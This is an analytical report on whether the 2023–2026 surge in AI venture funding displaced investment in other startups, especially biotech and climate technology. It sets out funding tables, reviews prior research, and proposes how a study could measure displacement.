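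Doubling venture capital in a local industry raised startup employment there by 39% and departures from startups by 44%. People who joined startups when local funding was twice as high were 3.5 percentage points more likely to leave within two years, probably because more of the startups failed. They were also 3.4 percentage points less likely to be working two years later for any company that had ever raised venture capital, a group that includes Google and Amazon.

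The careers of scientists and engineers suffered more than those of business staff. A doubling of local deals at the time they joined slowed their rise in seniority over five years by 15%, or about nine months. The effect was largest in occupations whose skills go out of date quickly. Bai also cites Hombert and Matray, who found that skilled workers who joined the information technology sector during the late-1990s boom earned less in the long run.

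Bai doesn't measure what the workers' previous employers lost, but the findings suggest the losses could outlast a boom. For example, a data scientist who leaves a drug company for an AI startup that fails may return with less useful skills than she would have gained by staying.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that when the American government spent more on research, much of the extra money raised the pay of existing scientists, especially physicists and aeronautical engineers. This happened because most research spending goes on salaries and the number of scientists grows slowly. Companies without government money had to pay more as well, and Goolsbee concluded that this crowded out some of their own inventive work. Estimates that ignore the pay increases may overstate the benefits of research policy by 30% to 50%.

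According to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, the pay increases didn't extend to mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defense. If AI has similar effects, a drug company will have to pay more for machine-learning specialists but perhaps not for laboratory chemists. Private investors, not the government, are funding the AI boom, but employers competing for the same workers face higher salaries either way.

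Workers outside research also change jobs. In Kwon and Sorenson's data, doubling venture capital was associated with a 2% fall in average pay in the lowest-paid quarter of local services. In UCLA Anderson Review's *Silicon Valley Syndrome*, Sorenson explains that restaurants and shops appear to have lost their most employable staff to better jobs, which lowered average pay even though individual wages probably didn't fall.

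The link between AI funding and AI hiring in Europe looks fragile so far. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) found that a country's AI hiring index tended to be higher the year after it received more venture capital. The link appeared only with adjustments for differences between countries and years, and it disappeared in a comparison of industries. A hiring index also doesn't show which fields the new employees left.

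### What a study of the AI boom would need

A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no estimate of AI's effect on funding for startups outside AI. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) argues that spending on data centers is crowding out investment throughout the economy, but his claim is about total investment. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Generative AI is changing how startups scale* describes more relevant research, which found that venture firms concentrated in the industries most affected by generative AI made initial rounds about 12% smaller and invested about 8% more often. Those firms changed how they divide their money, but the figures don't measure whether other industries received less of it.

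Comparing AI startups with other startups before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't isolate displacement, because the comparison assumes that AI didn't affect the other startups, which is the question being studied. If AI funding rises from $100 million to $150 million and other funding falls from $100 million to $80 million, this method would give an estimated gain of $70 million for AI startups, without showing that $20 million of it is the other startups' loss. Hentschel (2024) had a related problem in a bachelor's thesis on German venture deals, where ChatGPT's release appeared to have the same effect on companies outside AI as on AI companies.

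*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* used ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as the turning point in four statistical designs. In three of them, the trends had already diverged before the release, so the later differences can't be attributed to it. The fourth passed the test for earlier divergence but found no effect after the release.

It would work better to compare similar biotech companies by how much their investors had in AI before the boom, for example in 2021. A researcher could follow the companies through the boom and estimate

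funding = *β* × (investor's earlier AI exposure × size of the AI boom) + company effect + sector-and-quarter effect

A negative *β* would mean that companies with heavily exposed investors raised less than similar companies with less exposed investors in the same sector and quarter. Higher interest rates or new drug-pricing rules would affect both groups of biotech companies, so the sector-and-quarter effect would remove much of their influence.

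*Propagation of Financial Shocks*, Townsend's study of the internet crash, used this approach. It found that when venture firms' internet companies failed, the firms' other companies had more trouble raising another round. If the firms had been dividing a fixed sum, those failures would have left more money for the other companies. Heavy losses may have made it harder for the firms to raise their next funds. In a boom, the same process could work in reverse and help biotech companies with AI-exposed investors, so *β* might be positive.

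The researcher could measure each venture firm's exposure to AI by counting its AI deals before the boom. This would reflect where the firm's partners spend their time better than a measure based on dollars, which would mostly record which firms held stakes in a few giant companies. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture dollars committed to American startups in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts very large deals at about 73% of the value of AI investment in 2025. The researcher could then check whether excluding the largest rounds changes the result.

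Firms with many AI investments may also differ in how they choose companies. HEC Paris' *How AI skews VC funding away from breakthroughs* describes research by Maxime Bonelli, who found that venture firms using AI to screen startups favored companies that resembled earlier ones. If firms with many AI investments use such tools more than others do, they might turn down unusual biotech companies even if AI startups hadn't taken any of the money. The study would need to record which firms use these tools and confirm that both groups of biotech companies had similar funding trends before the boom.

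A study of displacement should count money from all investors, because a company that loses one backer may find another. It should also classify companies by what they did before the boom, so that companies relabelling themselves as AI aren't mistaken for displacement. To include startups that never raised a first round, researchers could start from a list of companies that had won government research grants and see how many later found investors.

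Even a well-run comparison would measure only the difference between exposed and unexposed companies. Suppose AI lowers funding by 12% for biotech companies with exposed investors and by 8% for the rest, because pension funds are committing less to biotech funds of every kind. The comparison would show a loss of only 4 percentage points. If the less exposed investors had instead increased their biotech funding, the comparison could overstate the total loss.

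A second comparison, between limited partners, could capture much of the missing effect. Before the boom, some pension funds and endowments had committed far more money to AI-focused venture firms than others. If those with larger AI commitments later cut their commitments to biotech and climate funds by more than similar institutions did, that would be evidence of displacement at the stage where specialist funds are most vulnerable. The researcher could then convert both sets of losses into dollars, without counting the same money twice, and estimate the displacement rate.

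## Where venture money has gone since 2022

Startups outside AI raised slightly more money worldwide in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but their share of venture funding fell from 54% to 36%. Both shares are based on first reports by Crunchbase, a database of startup financing. Venture funding totaled $97 billion in the third quarter of 2025, with about 46% going to AI, according to Chauhan's *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*. In the same quarter of 2026, it totaled $159 billion, including $102 billion for AI, according to International Business Times.

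| Worldwide funding | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $45 billion | $102 billion | about +130% |
| Everything else | $52 billion | $57 billion | +9% |
| Total | $97 billion | $159 billion | +64% |

If prices rose by about 3% over the year, the real increase outside AI was about 6%.

First reports are incomplete because companies disclose some rounds months late. International Business Times puts AI's 2026 share 14 points above the previous year's, which implies that Crunchbase has since raised its 2025 figure from 46% to 50%. If Crunchbase's total for the third quarter of 2025 stayed at $97 billion, startups outside AI received $48.5 billion, and their funding then grew by 18%. Crunchbase has probably raised the total as well, but funding outside AI still grew unless the new total is above $114 billion, 18% more than first reported. KPMG,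 an accounting firm with its own quarterly count, raised its total for the same quarter by only 4%, from $120.7 billion in KPMG's *Global VC investment rises in Q3'25* (2025) to $125.6 billion in InVenture's *Global Venture Capital Investment Peaks in 2025*.

Crowding out is still possible despite this growth, since other startups might have raised $70 billion without the boom. A longer series gives a better idea of how much they could have expected to raise.

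### American funding since 2019

The best series covers the United States and comes from PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q2 2026* (2026). PitchBook drew all the annual totals from its database on June 30, 2026. The last row below uses NVCA's later figures for the first nine months of 2026. Non-AI funding is the total minus AI funding. The column in 2025 dollars uses the American consumer price index and assumes that prices in 2026 are 3% higher than in 2025.

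| Year | Total ($ billion) | AI ($ billion) | Non-AI ($ billion) | Non-AI in 2025 dollars (billion) | All deals | AI deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 156.3 | 38.3 | 118.0 | 149 | 14,023 | 3,207 |
| 2020 | 176.1 | 49.8 | 126.3 | 157 | 14,221 | 3,517 |
| 2021 | 358.6 | 121.2 | 237.4 | 282 | 19,699 | 5,248 |
| 2022 | 236.6 | 84.1 | 152.5 | 168 | 18,303 | 5,220 |
| 2023 | 166.2 | 70.6 | 95.6 | 101 | 15,475 | 4,965 |
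| 2024 | 215.2 | 115.8 | 99.4 | 102 | 15,407 | 5,840 |
| 2025 | 319.2 | 209.0 | 110.2 | 110 | 16,348 | 6,827 |
| January–June 2026 | 412.7 | 355.9 | 56.8 | 55 | 9,646 | 3,258 |
| January–September 2026 | 515.8 | 427 | 89 | 87 | about 14,700 | – |

The count of all deals includes PitchBook's estimate of deals that companies haven't reported yet, but the AI count doesn't, so recent AI counts look low by comparison.

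Non-AI funding fell by $142 billion between 2021 and 2023. AI funding also fell, by $51 billion, so AI companies can't have absorbed the missing money. Higher interest rates and a shortage of exits fit the timing much better.

The case for crowding out rests on the period from 2023 to 2025, when AI funding rose by $138 billion and all other funding rose by only $15 billion. After inflation, non-AI funding in 2025 was 26% below its 2019 level and 12% below its average for 2016 to 2019. Something kept it from recovering while investors were putting large sums into startups.

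How much of this the AI boom could explain depends on what other startups would have raised without it. The next table shows three possibilities for the first nine months of 2026. It assumes that AI funding would otherwise have stayed at its 2023 pace after inflation, which would mean the boom added about $369 billion.

| Without the boom, non-AI funding would have matched its pace in | Expected amount | Actual amount | Shortfall | Displacement rate |
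|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78 billion | $89 billion | −$11 billion | −0.03 |
| 2019 | $115 billion | $89 billion | $26 billion | 0.07 |
| 2021 | $218 billion | $89 billion | $129 billion | 0.35 |

The 2021 pace is an unlikely benchmark because interest rates were near zero and exits were plentiful that year, so a rate of 0.35 is close to a ceiling. A rate of 1 would mean that non-AI startups could have raised $458 billion in nine months, more than all American startups raised in any full year before 2026.

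Even a low crowding-out rate can mean a serious loss when the boom is this large. In the 2019 case, other startups lose only 7 cents for each extra dollar that AI receives, but that adds up to $26 billion, or 22% of what they would have raised.

These estimates also attribute to AI the effects of everything else that changed after 2019, including higher interest rates. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* proves a general version of this problem. Publishing the amounts behind a ratio removes one source of bias, but shocks that affect both the boom and the outcome can still distort the estimates.

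### What counts as an AI company

Measured non-AI funding also depends on which companies a database labels as AI. PitchBook can list a company under several fields. Of 15 highly valued private companies that PitchBook and NVCA profiled in June 2026, 13 carried the AI and machine learning label, including Stripe, which processes payments, Ramp, which issues corporate cards, and Rippling, which sells payroll software. If non-AI funding is calculated by subtracting AI funding from the total, a $5 billion round for Stripe would add nothing to it.

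Robotics and defense companies can also fall into more than one field, as drug developers that use machine learning do. Shield AI, which develops autonomous military aircraft, is labeled as both AI and robotics. At the end of 2025, the ten fields in NVCA's chart of startup value added up to $14 trillion. The companies' actual total was about $8.4 trillion, according to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025).

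Databases differ most in how they classify small companies. CB Insights classed 23% of deals in the third quarter of 2025 as AI, according to Foley & Lardner's *What’s new in venture capital?* (2025). PitchBook's figure for the whole year was nearly a third, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026). Their figures for AI's share of dollars were closer, at 51% for CB Insights through the third quarter and more than half for PitchBook. A few very large rounds dominate the dollar totals, and the companies that raised them, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are clearly AI companies.

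Venture totals differ so much between databases that mixing them can produce errors larger than the changes being studied. For 2025, PitchBook counted $512 billion of venture investment worldwide and Crunchbase counted $440 billion. For the first nine months of 2026, Crunchbase's first reports add up to $669 billion and KPMG's to $731 billion, while Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) gives $698.3 billion. The highest and lowest of these nine-month totals differ by $62 billion, which is more than all non-AI startups raised in the third quarter.

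A broad definition of AI makes crowding out look worse than it is, and the error grows as AI funding grows. If a tenth of the AI funding in Crunchbase's figures should be counted under payments, robotics or drug companies instead, reclassifying it would add $10 billion to non-AI funding in the third quarter of 2026 but only $4.5 billion a year earlier. Non-AI funding would then have grown by 18% over that year instead of 9%.

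AI's share of American deals rose from about 27% in 2021 to 43% in 2025, but relabelling explains only part of that growth. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) classified startups using their websites and other public evidence, counting a company as "AI-native" only if its product depended on generative AI. Of the startups founded in 2023 or later that they could classify, 42.8% were AI-native.

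### A few very large rounds

Five American companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *Venture Monitor Q1 2026* (2026). That was nearly 60% of the $332.9 billion worldwide total reported in KPMG's *Venture Pulse Q2 2026* (2026). OpenAI alone raised $122 billion.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic raised $217 billion of the $510 billion that startups raised worldwide, as Riley reported in *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half as AI boom* (2026). Without those two companies, the total would have been $293 billion, well below the previous half-year record of $375 billion, set in late 2021.

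Headline amounts also overstate how much new money arrives in a quarter. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in the second quarter, and companies often receive large rounds in installments.

Funding was less concentrated in the third quarter. A record 27 companies raised $1 billion or more, but together they took about a third of all funding, compared with 53% for the 16 companies that raised that much in the second quarter. Half of the third quarter's money went to companies founded since 2022, and the aerospace, robotics, semiconductor and energy sectors each raised at least $10 billion. Many of these companies supply or use AI, so their funding doesn't show that money reached fields unrelated to AI.

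In the United States, venture rounds below $100 million have raised money at a fairly steady pace since 2024. They raised $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025, and $51 billion in the first half of 2026. Their share of venture dollars fell from 43.8% to 33.1% to 12.5% over the same periods because mega-rounds, those of $100 million or more, grew much faster. AI companies may have taken a growing part of the money raised in smaller rounds.

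### Who supplied the money

In the first half of 2026, American startups raised $412.7 billion, while venture funds raised $72.4 billion. Startups also raised far more than venture funds did in 2025. Corporations, private equity firms and "crossover" investors joined deals worth $379.4 billion, or 92% of the startup total. Crossover investors are mutual funds, hedge funds, sovereign funds and other asset managers that usually buy public shares. The 92% overstates the three groups' contribution because it counts the full value of every deal they joined, including what venture firms put in.

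Most of this money probably wouldn't have gone to small startups. In 2025, outside investors joined 22.5% of seed deals, which finance the youngest companies, compared with 53.6% of deals at the most mature stage. A sovereign fund that missed OpenAI's funding round would be more likely to buy public shares or a stake in another large company than to back a dozen small startups.

Mature startups outside AI have more to lose than very small ones. A robotics company looking for $150 million may well be competing with Anthropic for the same investor, even if a three-person startup isn't. Deals involving crossover investors were worth more than twice as much in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025, but the number of those deals fell to its lowest since 2019. PitchBook and NVCA believe that these investors' caution has hurt growing companies that relied on them for money before going public.

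Corporations have cut back on venture investing too. They joined 4,295 American deals in all of 2021 and 1,072 in the first half of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA think many are keeping cash to cover their own rising AI costs. If so, corporate spending on AI is reducing startup funding, and totals of AI venture investment don't include that spending.

These outside sources help explain how the overall displacement rate could be low even if venture funds have little spare money. If four-fifths of the boom's money would never have gone to other startups, an overall rate of 0.07 means a rate of 0.35 for the remaining fifth. A biotech founder who depends on general venture firms might then see much more displacement than the national totals suggest.

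### Deal counts

Investors seem to be making far fewer deals worldwide. CB Insights' *State of Venture Q1'26* (2026) counted 6,598 deals in the first quarter of 2026, the fewest since late 2016 and 61% below the peak in early 2022. *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) reported a further decline during 2026.

Late reporting could account for much of that recent decline, because older counts have had more time to add deals that were reported late. KPMG first counted 7,579 deals for the third quarter of 2025 but later raised the number to 9,434. Its first count for the third quarter of 2026 was 8,341 (KPMG, 2026), which is 12% below the revised count for the year before but 10% above the first one.

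The 61% drop is too large for late reporting to explain, but it began in 2022, when AI funding was also falling.

The number of venture deals in America appears to be recovering, including outside AI. PitchBook estimates that startups completed 9,646 deals in the first half of 2026, well ahead of the 2025 pace. More than 10,000 companies were on course to raise their first venture round during the year, which would be a record. If AI's share of unreported deals is the same as its share of reported ones, non-AI deals fell from about 14,500 in 2021 to 9,300 in 2025, then recovered in 2026 to an annual pace of about 11,000, roughly the 2019 level.

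Startups outside AI have been slower to raise a second round. Of American startups that raised their first round in 2025, 12.1% of AI companies had raised another by June 2026, compared with 6.9% of the rest. AI companies may grow faster or spend their cash sooner, so the gap doesn't prove that AI is drawing money away from other startups. But it fits Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's account, in which early investors worry about who will pay for the next stage.

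The top 15 venture firms also made 22.5% fewer early-stage deals while investing about the same amount, according to PitchBook's *Q3 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*. Larger checks can shut out some startups even when a firm's budget hasn't shrunk.

### Fundraising by venture firms

Limited partners are giving venture firms plenty of money again, but a few firms receive most of it.

| Year | Raised by American venture funds | Funds closed | First-time funds closed |
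|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $64.7 billion | 799 | 223 |
| 2021 | $166.7 billion | 1,611 | 460 |
| 2022 | $222.4 billion | 1,817 | 479 |
| 2023 | $111.1 billion | 1,444 | 413 |
| 2024 | $115.6 billion | 1,218 | 285 |
| 2025 | $74.9 billion | 907 | 146 |
| January–June 2026 | $72.4 billion | 405 | 53 |

The 2025 amount has risen from the $67 billion that NVCA first reported. By the end of September 2026, the year's total had reached $108.5 billion.

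Andreessen Horowitz, Founders Fund and Thrive Capital raised 48.1% of the money that went into venture funds in the first half of 2026. Through September, funds of $500 million or more raised 78.1% of the total, and all smaller funds together raised about $24 billion. Much of the money in the largest funds is likely to go to AI.

The number of funds is now close to its 2019 level, so part of the decline is a return to normal after an unusual boom. But only 81 first-time funds completed fundraising in the first nine months of 2026, fewer than half the 2019 pace. The shortage of new funds could narrow the range of technologies funded in later years, especially if new managers are more willing than established ones to back unfashionable fields.

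AI probably didn't start the decline, because fundraising halved in 2023, when AI investment was at its lowest since 2020 and limited partners were already short of cash. PitchBook and NVCA argue that when limited partners have little cash, they commit it to the managers they trust most.

Fund managers say AI influences which firms those are. In an interview published with PitchBook and NVCA's figures, Rick Zullo of Equal Ventures said that firms in favor close their funds very quickly, while others struggle even with solid returns on paper. Nisha Dua of BBG Ventures said that limited partners are following the crowd but also looking for ways to diversify. Both managers compete for this money, and two people can't represent the hundreds of firms trying to raise it.

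The AI boom may eventually ease the cash shortage. SpaceX, which had bought the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026 valued at $1.7 trillion, and OpenAI and Anthropic have filed to go public. The cash will take time to reach limited partners, because existing investors usually have to wait after a listing before selling their shares. Many limited partners own no part of these companies, so the listings will give them no new money to invest in other fields.

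### Prices and stranded companies

AI companies raise money at much higher valuations than other companies at the same stage. The table gives median valuations before the new money arrives, in millions of dollars. Series A is usually the first large round after seed funding, and later letters mark later rounds. The last column is calculated backward from PitchBook and NVCA's figures for valuation growth since 2021.

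| Round | AI, first half of 2026 | Non-AI, first half of 2026 | All companies, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 83 | 44 | about 34 |
| Series B | 267 | 134 | about 103 |
| Series C | 648 | 398 | about 280 |
| Series D and later | 4,250 | 644 | less than 1,016 |

At Series A, B and C, the median non-AI company raised at a higher price than the median company overall did in 2021, even after adjusting for inflation, whereas crowding out should push prices outside AI down. The price gap between AI and other companies comes mainly from exceptionally high AI prices.

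Valuations are an incomplete test of crowding out because they leave out companies that can't raise money. If investors now fund only the best non-AI companies, the median valuation could rise even while most founders are worse off. Some weak valuations also go unreported. Ginger Chambless of J.P. Morgan notes that startups without a strong AI story often don't disclose their terms, which can be a sign of a flat or lower valuation.

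Mature companies again show the clearest strain. Fenwick's *Q3 2025 Venture Beacon* found that the share of companies at Series C or later accepting a lower valuation rose from 16% in the first half of 2025 to more than 28% in the third quarter. AI companies were valued at 20 times their revenue, compared with 8 times for other companies.

Many companies that raised money at the 2021 peak have been unable or unwilling to do so again. At the end of 2025, roughly 350 American unicorns (private companies valued at $1 billion or more), or 41% of the total, had not raised money since at least 2022. Many of them probably sell software, because software is the largest field by value among venture-backed companies.

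Investors valued these companies when interest rates were near zero, and raising money now might mean accepting a lower valuation. AI can also hurt them by competing for their customers. If an AI product can do the same job as a company's payroll software for less, investors will turn the company down however much money they have. That isn't crowding out, although it leaves the company just as short of funds.

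Newer software companies were still raising plenty of money. Software startups that use Carta, which manages ownership records, raised $8.98 billion in the third quarter of 2025, nearly twice as much as startups in any other field, according to Carta's *Q3 2025 State of Private Markets*. An investor who moves from an old software company to a new AI one may stay within the same field, as Popp and Newell's oil refiners did.

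Borrowing is less of an alternative to venture capital than it was. American startups took out 280 loans in the first half of 2026, compared with 1,119 in all of 2025. Lenders had been retreating since 2022, and one of the most important, Silicon Valley Bank, failed in 2023. Startups borrowed $64.7 billion in those six months, which was large by past standards, but $20 billion of it refinanced SpaceX's debt.

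Some financial technology and crypto companies have still attracted investment. Kalshi, which runs a prediction market, was one of seven American companies to raise at least $1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. PitchBook and NVCA also name crypto as one of the few fields where companies could still list on the stock market. But PitchBook labels Stripe, Ramp and the prediction market Polymarket as both financial technology and AI, so a total that excludes AI would miss some of the most valuable financial technology companies.

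### Generative AI and new companies

AI can also make it cheaper to start a company. Bena and colleagues compared American industries by how much of their work people were already doing with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. After generative AI became widely available, the number of new firms rose by over 20% more in industries above the median on this measure than in the others. Startups also appeared in more places, including regions with little venture capital.

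The companies were smaller, but there were enough of them to raise employment in new firms by 7% relative to less exposed industries. Founders also emphasized their fundraising experience less. A shortage of venture money may matter less than it would have five years earlier to a founder who can build a product with AI tools and two colleagues.

A second study found a smaller effect among startups of the kind venture capitalists fund. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) divided the country into markets, each an industry within a state. After ChatGPT's release, 6% more startups formed in markets more exposed to generative AI. This is the study UNC Kenan-Flagler described, in which venture firms active in exposed industries made smaller but more frequent investments. Those firms didn't invest significantly less overall, so their money went to more companies.

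The boom may have drawn founders from less exposed industries into more exposed ones, so neither result shows that startup formation rose by those amounts across the economy.

The gains are also larger for work that people can do on a computer. By Bena and colleagues' measure, software has high exposure, manufacturing and health care have medium exposure, and mining has little. AI tools may help a battery company write code and marketing, but they could also lead more software companies to compete with it for venture money, as cloud computing did after 2006.

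## Biotech and climate technology during the AI boom

Founders and investors who say that AI is depriving other fields of investment often mean biotech or climate technology. Both raised much more in 2021 than in 2025, but funding for neither fell steadily as AI funding grew.

The table below compares biotech and climate technology with AI. It uses figures for life sciences, a somewhat wider category than biotech. The AI and life sciences columns cover the United States, and the climate columns cover the world. The life sciences figures up to 2024 come from PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2025), the 2025 amount from NVCA, and the 2026 figures from the law firm Orrick's *A Quarterly Report on Financing Trends* (2026). The climate figures come from PitchBook's *Climate Tech VC Trends* (2026) and, for 2026, Green Builder Media's *Where the smart money is going* (2026).

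| Year | AI ($ billion) | Life sciences ($ billion) | Life sciences deals | Climate ($ billion) | Climate deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 38.3 | 27.1 | 2,047 | 19.2 | 1,574 |
| 2020 | 49.8 | 40.2 | 2,185 | 28.3 | 2,006 |
| 2021 | 121.2 | 54.8 | 2,689 | 60.1 | 3,088 |
| 2022 | 84.1 | 40.9 | 2,214 | 58.7 | 3,243 |
| 2023 | 70.6 | 30.1 | 1,999 | 51.0 | 3,320 |
| 2024 | 115.8 | 37.4 | 1,946 | 42.0 | 2,958 |
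| 2025 | 209.0 | 37.3 | 1,274 by September | 43.3 | 2,261 |
| January–June 2026 | 355.9 | 14.9 | 633 | 29.2 | 1,087 |

### Biotech through 2025

AI and life sciences funding rose and fell together until 2024, peaking in 2021, reaching a low in 2023 and growing the next year. A shared cause such as interest rates could produce that pattern even if AI drew some investment away from biotech. But AI is a poor explanation for biotech's largest funding drop, $25 billion between 2021 and 2023, because AI funding was falling too.

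Between 2023 and 2025, AI funding nearly tripled and life sciences funding rose by about a quarter. After inflation, life sciences companies raised about 9% more in 2025 than in 2019, while American startups outside AI raised 26% less. This comparison makes biotech look somewhat stronger than it was, because some drug developers count as both AI and life sciences companies.

Life sciences funding grew by about 13% a year from 2015 to 2019. At that pace, it would have reached $56 billion in 2025, $19 billion more than the actual total. AI funding rose by $138 billion from 2023 to 2025, so if AI caused the whole shortfall, the displacement rate would be 0.14 for life sciences alone. This estimate is on the high side, because interest rates were low in the late 2010s and few investors would have expected such growth to continue once rates rose.

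Life sciences fundraising was weak in the first half of 2025, at 42.7% of the total for all of 2024, according to Orrick's *From Federal to State* (2025). AI was already lifting other venture fields, but Orrick noted that the revival had not reached life sciences and took this as a sign that investors were still wary of expensive clinical trials.

Biotech companies also found it much harder to go public. Eight American drug and biotech companies listed in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 22 in all of 2024 and an average of 39 a year over the past decade. Technology companies meanwhile had their best year for listings since 2021 and accounted for 95.1% of the value created through listings.

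This contrast could reflect crowding out, since stock market investors can choose between a software company and a drug developer. PitchBook-NVCA instead mostly blamed the Trump administration's policies. Biotech companies faced possible price controls, uncertain funding and official rhetoric against vaccines, and many delayed their listings rather than risk a poor debut. Listings had been well below average in 2024, before most of these policies.

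Several of biotech's other problems arrived in 2025, as AI funding surged.

| Rival cause | Timing | Companies most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Poor returns on investments made during the pandemic | After the 2021 peak | Those whose backers need to raise a new fund |
| Disappointing sales and side effects in cell and gene therapy | Since 2022 | Developers of those therapies |
| Pressure to lower American drug prices | Executive order in May 2025 | All drug developers |
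| Cuts to federal research funding and turnover at the drug regulator | 2025 and 2026 | University spinouts and companies planning trials |
| Lapse of federal research grants for small businesses | Autumn 2025, restored by mid-2026 | The youngest companies |
| Ready-made drug candidates from China | Prominent by late 2025 | Startups doing their own early research |

S&P Global (2026) reported that the number of venture rounds for American biotech companies fell by 25.2% in a year, to 237, the lowest since at least 2021. The amount invested fell by 8.2%, to $13.3 billion. An adviser quoted in the report said that drug-pricing reforms, pressure on research funding and changes at regulators had made biotech seem riskier and lengthened investors' timelines.

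The median valuation of an American life sciences startup rose from $31.0 million in 2024 to $40.8 million in the first nine months of 2025, which doesn't suggest a general shortage of money. But investors were also choosing more mature companies, which would raise the median even if every company had become cheaper.

### Funds that can't buy AI shares

Specialist firms supply much of biotech's venture money, and they can't simply switch to AI. Aimee Raleigh, an investor at the biotech venture firm Atlas Venture, argues that AI has enlarged venture capital rather than taken money earmarked for life sciences. *Stay Humble* (Raleigh, 2026) reports that the assets managed by life sciences venture firms stayed at about $200 billion from 2022 to 2025, while those of other venture firms grew about 20% a year.

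These figures are good evidence against a large shift of existing biotech money into AI, but weaker evidence about whether AI attracted new money that would otherwise have gone to biotech funds. If an endowment put its next $50 million into an AI fund instead of a biotech fund, biotech assets would stay flat and technology assets would grow, as they did here. Inflation also reduced the purchasing power of that $200 billion by about 9%.

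PitchBook's *2026 Healthcare Outlook* attributes the lack of growth more simply to biotech funds' poor performance after they invested badly during the pandemic. Limited partners might therefore have held back even without better opportunities in AI.

AI could have made biotech's poor returns harder for investors to accept. Raleigh estimates that biotech companies rarely sell or trade for more than $5 billion to $10 billion, so one success can't make up for as many failures as a stake in a leading AI company could. Limited partners who have seen AI valuations pass $800 billion may now want higher returns from biotech funds, in which case AI would be crowding out biotech investment by making it harder for those funds to raise money.

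### Biotech's recovery in 2026

Biotech funding recovered while AI was raising record amounts. BioPharma Dive (2026), which tracks companies backed by 26 venture firms, counted more than $9.1 billion of investment in the first half of 2026, the most for a first half since 2022. Thirteen biotech companies went public, raising $4.5 billion, and most were trading above their listing price at midyear. Drug companies and other buyers had agreed to 38 acquisitions, the fastest pace in at least seven years.

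*UK biotech poised for record VC year after maintaining recovery momentum* (Barrie, 2026) reports that British biotech generally raised more in the third quarter of 2026 even though total British venture investment fell. Biotech's own prospects evidently mattered more to its investors than the overall supply of venture money.

Funding for American life sciences as a whole may not have recovered as strongly. If Orrick's total for 2024 was close to the $37.4 billion in the table, companies raised about $16 billion in the first half of 2025, slightly more than the $14.9 billion Orrick reported for the first half of 2026. Late reports will probably raise the 2026 figure. BioPharma Dive's total also includes $2.1 billion raised by Isomorphic Labs, an AI drug developer that grew out of Google DeepMind.

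Biotech's recovery shows that AI and biotech do not compete for a fixed sum of investment. American AI companies raised $251 billion more in the first half of 2026 than in an average half of 2025. If that money had come from other startups, biotech should have had almost nothing left.

It doesn't rule out a much lower displacement rate. If life sciences had lost one cent for each of those extra dollars, the loss would have been $2.5 billion, about a seventh of what they would otherwise have raised. Listings and acquisitions improved at the same time, which could easily have hidden a loss of that size.

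The rise in acquisitions and listings also best explains the recovery. These exits returned cash to biotech investors and raised the price they could expect for their next company. In the two-sector model, this is a rise in *a*, the return on biotech's best projects, which brings more money into biotech even when AI has raised the return that investors require.

### Fewer young biotech companies

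The number of biotech rounds hardly changed during the recovery. BioCentury's *Biotech drew more venture dollars in 1H26 as deal count stayed lean* (2026) reports 366 rounds with disclosed amounts in the first half of 2026, compared with 371 a year earlier and 663 in the first half of 2021. The median round was $23.7 million, close to the 2021 record, and the 14 largest rounds raised nearly a third of the money.

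Companies with drugs already in human trials received 42 of the funding rounds BioPharma Dive tracked, or nearly two-thirds. First-time founders and companies seeking seed funding had a harder time raising money than five years earlier. *Young startups miss out on biotech venture funding rebound, MassBio says* (Wu, 2026) described a similar divide in Massachusetts, where funding slowed for young companies with what the state's biotech association called the "riskiest science".

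AI might contribute to this shortage by making early backers worry about who will fund later rounds, which favors drugs close to approval. But biotech investors also have strong reasons unrelated to AI to choose such drugs. A new company can license a promising drug from China and begin trials within months, rather than spend years looking for one. Braveheart Bio, for example, raised $185 million in its first round to develop heart drugs from the Chinese company Hengrui (Lazarus, 2026, *AI is reviving tech sectors that VCs had all but forgotten*).

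This looks more like a shift within biotech, similar to the one Popp and Newell found among oil refiners, than a move from biotech to AI. A venture firm that pays for a Chinese drug instead of an American laboratory keeps its money in biotech but funds less early research. Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding to experience 'continued, albeit disciplined' recovery in 2026* reported that investors in 2025 also preferred drugs that had already passed some tests over platforms, which are technologies that might yield many drugs. The median early-stage round still grew by 77% that year, so companies that satisfied investors could raise large sums.

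Cell and gene therapy had its own problems. Its developers were on course to raise about $2 billion in 2026, as in most years since 2022. A PitchBook analyst told BioPharma Dive that investors were worried about side effects, changes at the drug regulator, and poor sales of treatments such as the gene-editing therapy Casgevy.

The world's top 15 venture firms made 10 early-stage biotech deals in the last quarter of 2025, their most since late 2022. Ten deals are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that these firms hadn't stopped investing in biotech because of AI. If generalist firms were abandoning biotech for AI, the shift would probably appear first among the largest ones.

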